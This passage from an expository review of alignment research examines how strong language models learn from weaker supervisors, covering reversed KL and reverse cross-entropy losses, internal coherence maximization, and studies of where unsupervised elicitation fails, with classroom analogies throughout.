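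But their experiments used two-choice questions, where there is no "rest" to ignore, and both divergences are zero when the model matches the label exactly. Here the difference lies in how strongly each label moves the model. If *p* is the model's probability for the right answer and *w* is the supervisor's, the push on the model's log-odds is *p* − *w* in ordinary training. With reversed KL it is

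*p*(1 − *p*) × [ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − ln(*w*/(1 − *w*))].

For a supervisor that gives the right answer 0.3, the push towards the wrong answer is as follows:

| Model's probability for the right answer | Ordinary KL | Reversed KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.05 |

An unsure model learns about equally from the label under both versions of the loss, but a very confident model almost ignores the label under reversed KL. It will do so even when the label is correct and the model is confident of a wrong answer.

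Reversed KL can also increase the influence of a supervisor's confident errors. If the model assigns the right answer a probability of 0.8 and the supervisor assigns it only 0.01, the push towards the wrong answer is 0.79 in ordinary training and 0.96 with reversed KL. Yao and colleagues warn that their method may amplify a supervisor's biases. This is a serious drawback when the supervisor's errors are misconceptions rather than hesitant guesses.

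Still, reversed KL beat ordinary KL in all 12 combinations of models and data when GPT-2 models learned to judge whether chatbot responses were helpful or harmless. In two of the 12, however, the strong model trained with a reversed loss did worse than its supervisor. Yao and colleagues prove that this can't happen if training changes only the last layer and certain other conditions hold, including that the model can represent the truth exactly. They tested only models with up to one or two billion parameters, so it's unclear whether the advantage would hold for larger ones.

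Xu and colleagues show that a related loss, reverse cross-entropy, is generally less sensitive to the supervisor's uncertainty. If the supervisor gives two answers equal probability, ordinary training moves the model towards 50–50 as well, even if it had given the right answer a high probability. Reverse cross-entropy leaves the model's probabilities unchanged in this case. Xu and colleagues also found that combining it with the ordinary loss consistently improved the strong model. Yao and colleagues put it inside the confidence loss, where it also did better than the ordinary version.

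### Doing without the supervisor's labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had the strong model label the training questions itself. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for labels that are mutually predictable, meaning that the model could guess each one from all the others, and that don't contradict one another. It gives a set of labels the score

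α × sum of log P(label | question and all other labelled questions) − number of contradictions.

The search works like this:

1. Give a few questions, usually eight, random labels.
2. Pick a question, show the model the other labelled questions as examples, and take the label it finds most likely.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try the combinations that would remove the contradiction and choose the one with the highest score.
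4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

The search can revisit questions it has already labelled, so it can correct early mistakes. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, final accuracy fell only moderately.

The rules about contradictions are simple. For example, two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be right, and response A can't be better than response B if B is better than A. These rules have little effect on the score. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50, so doubling the probability of one label adds 50 × ln 2, or about 35 points, while removing a contradiction adds only one or two. This is probably why the search needs a separate step to remove contradictions.

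Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned or prompted Llama models with the resulting labels.

| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels (ICM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution right? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Did a man write blog post A or B? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

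The reference labels are clean except in the third row, where each came from one human rater and the test used the majority view of four. People got only about 60 percent right on the blog posts, so human supervisors really are weaker than the model on this task.

ICM also worked on a much larger scale. Wen and colleagues used it to train a reward model from Claude 4 Sonnet, then used that model to train a chat assistant. On average, the assistant did about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. When they compared the reward models directly, however, one trained on 5,000 good human labels did better on average than the one trained with ICM. On two especially hard test sets, the reward model trained on human labels was right 66 percent of the time, while most of the others were close to chance.

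### How much of the gain comes from coherence?

The 90.9 percent on TruthfulQA, whose questions are about common misconceptions, is weak evidence that ICM can overcome them, because the contradiction rule for that test used the answer key. According to *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026), the rule required answers to the same question to share a label if they were both true or both false. One question asks for the biggest European city that isn't a capital, and its wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. A model that labels Rome false must then label the others false too, even if it would otherwise have accepted them.

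Shrivastava and colleagues also found that much simpler methods do nearly as well. Showing a model a few examples with random labels recovered 53 to 93 percent of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many clean labels. The random labels can't have taught the model any answers, so most of this gain must have come from showing it what kind of task it was doing. Using the model's own predictions as examples, with contradictions removed, recovered 83 to 100 percent. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, fine-tuning on clean labels improved by around 10 points and outperformed the unsupervised methods, presumably because it began to teach the model something new.

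They couldn't reproduce ICM reliably either. In one attempt, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75 percent and then collapsed to about 46 percent before the search finished. Someone with clean labels could have stopped the search in time, but an overseer who needed ICM wouldn't have those labels.

### Coherent and wrong

Wen and colleagues designed one task to defeat their method, ICM. They asked the model which of two poems was better, and counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connected good poetry with the sun. Unsupervised methods can bring out only ideas that are already prominent in the model.

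A false idea is more worrying when it is prominent and internally consistent. Someone who believes that distance from the Sun causes the seasons can label a set of questions consistently: the Earth is nearest the Sun in July, summers would be hotter if the orbit were more stretched, and a planet with a circular orbit would have no seasons. Each of these labels helps to predict the others. Wen and colleagues' rules compare only answers to the same question, so these labels would not violate them.

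*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for optimism. It shows that a model can improve by making its answers more coherent if pretraining has given it a good approximation of the process that produces the right answers. Such a model should then settle on the true account of the seasons, because it assigns that account a higher probability overall, and the false one may conflict with some of its other answers. But if the human text it learned from mostly repeats a misconception, making its answers more coherent may favour the misconception.

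Without such outside information, no method can succeed reliably. Li and Cai prove that in one of their two imaginary worlds, any procedure without clean labels will be wrong at least half the time about whether the model beats its supervisor, however it uses unlabelled data. Pretraining can help a language model identify which world it is in, but doesn't guarantee the right answer.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests related methods under harder conditions. It includes the method of feeding predictions back in as examples, but not ICM itself or the confidence loss. In one experiment, a model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, and a character in the prompt agreed with one of them at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy.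 Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, apparently because it was less noticeable to the model than the character's opinion. When the task was to judge whether statements by politicians and others were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

The methods also did poorly on unbalanced data. When Canavan and colleagues trained on sequences of computer commands, at least 99 percent of them safe, only one method could rank a malicious sequence above a safe one more than 75 percent of the time. That method reached 87 percent with a 70B model, and had learned from clean labels on a much easier task, judging which of two numbers was larger. Combining several unsupervised classifiers, or mixing them with easy clean labels, helped only sometimes. An overseer without clean labels for the real task might not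 notice any of these failures.

### Is this like questioning a teacher?

A teacher who invites her pupils to question her lets them disagree and gives them a reason to check what she says. The confidence loss lets a model disagree by giving more weight to the answer the model already has, but it doesn't lead the model to examine the question again. For people, the checking seems to matter more, since marking each error helped Marsh and Fazio's readers but a general warning didn't.

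The confidence loss is closer to the rule for sensible deference, but that rule compares the learner's confidence with the teacher's reliability on the question at hand. The loss uses the same *a* for every question, and because it rounds the model's confidence, a hesitant answer just above the threshold counts as much as a near-certain one. The loss and the rule agree only when the model is generally more reliable than its supervisor, which is also when the loss worked best.

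Under reversed KL, the errors a model is most confident in are the hardest to correct, which is almost the opposite of what happens in people, who tend to correct such errors most readily (the hypercorrection effect). Reverse cross-entropy has a better classroom parallel. A model trained with it learns little from a hesitant supervisor, much as Koenig and Harris's preschoolers mistrusted a speaker who admitted ignorance. Hesitation is a useful sign of ignorance in both cases, but a teacher who is confidently wrong gives no such sign.

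ICM is the closest of these methods to peer discussion, because a contradiction between two answers can change either one. But pupils in a discussion know different things and give reasons that the others can test. ICM takes every label from the same model and keeps a label because it fits the others, so it is more like a discussion among pupils who all share a misconception.

Even such a group might make progress if one pupil remembered a fact that didn't fit the misconception. For example, Australia and Canada have opposite seasons, which doesn't fit the idea that the Earth's distance from the sun causes them. Wen and colleagues think mutual predictability may capture some connections of this kind, if the model already makes them. Otherwise, someone would have to write a rule that the two claims conflict, and they would need to see what is wrong with the misconception to write it.
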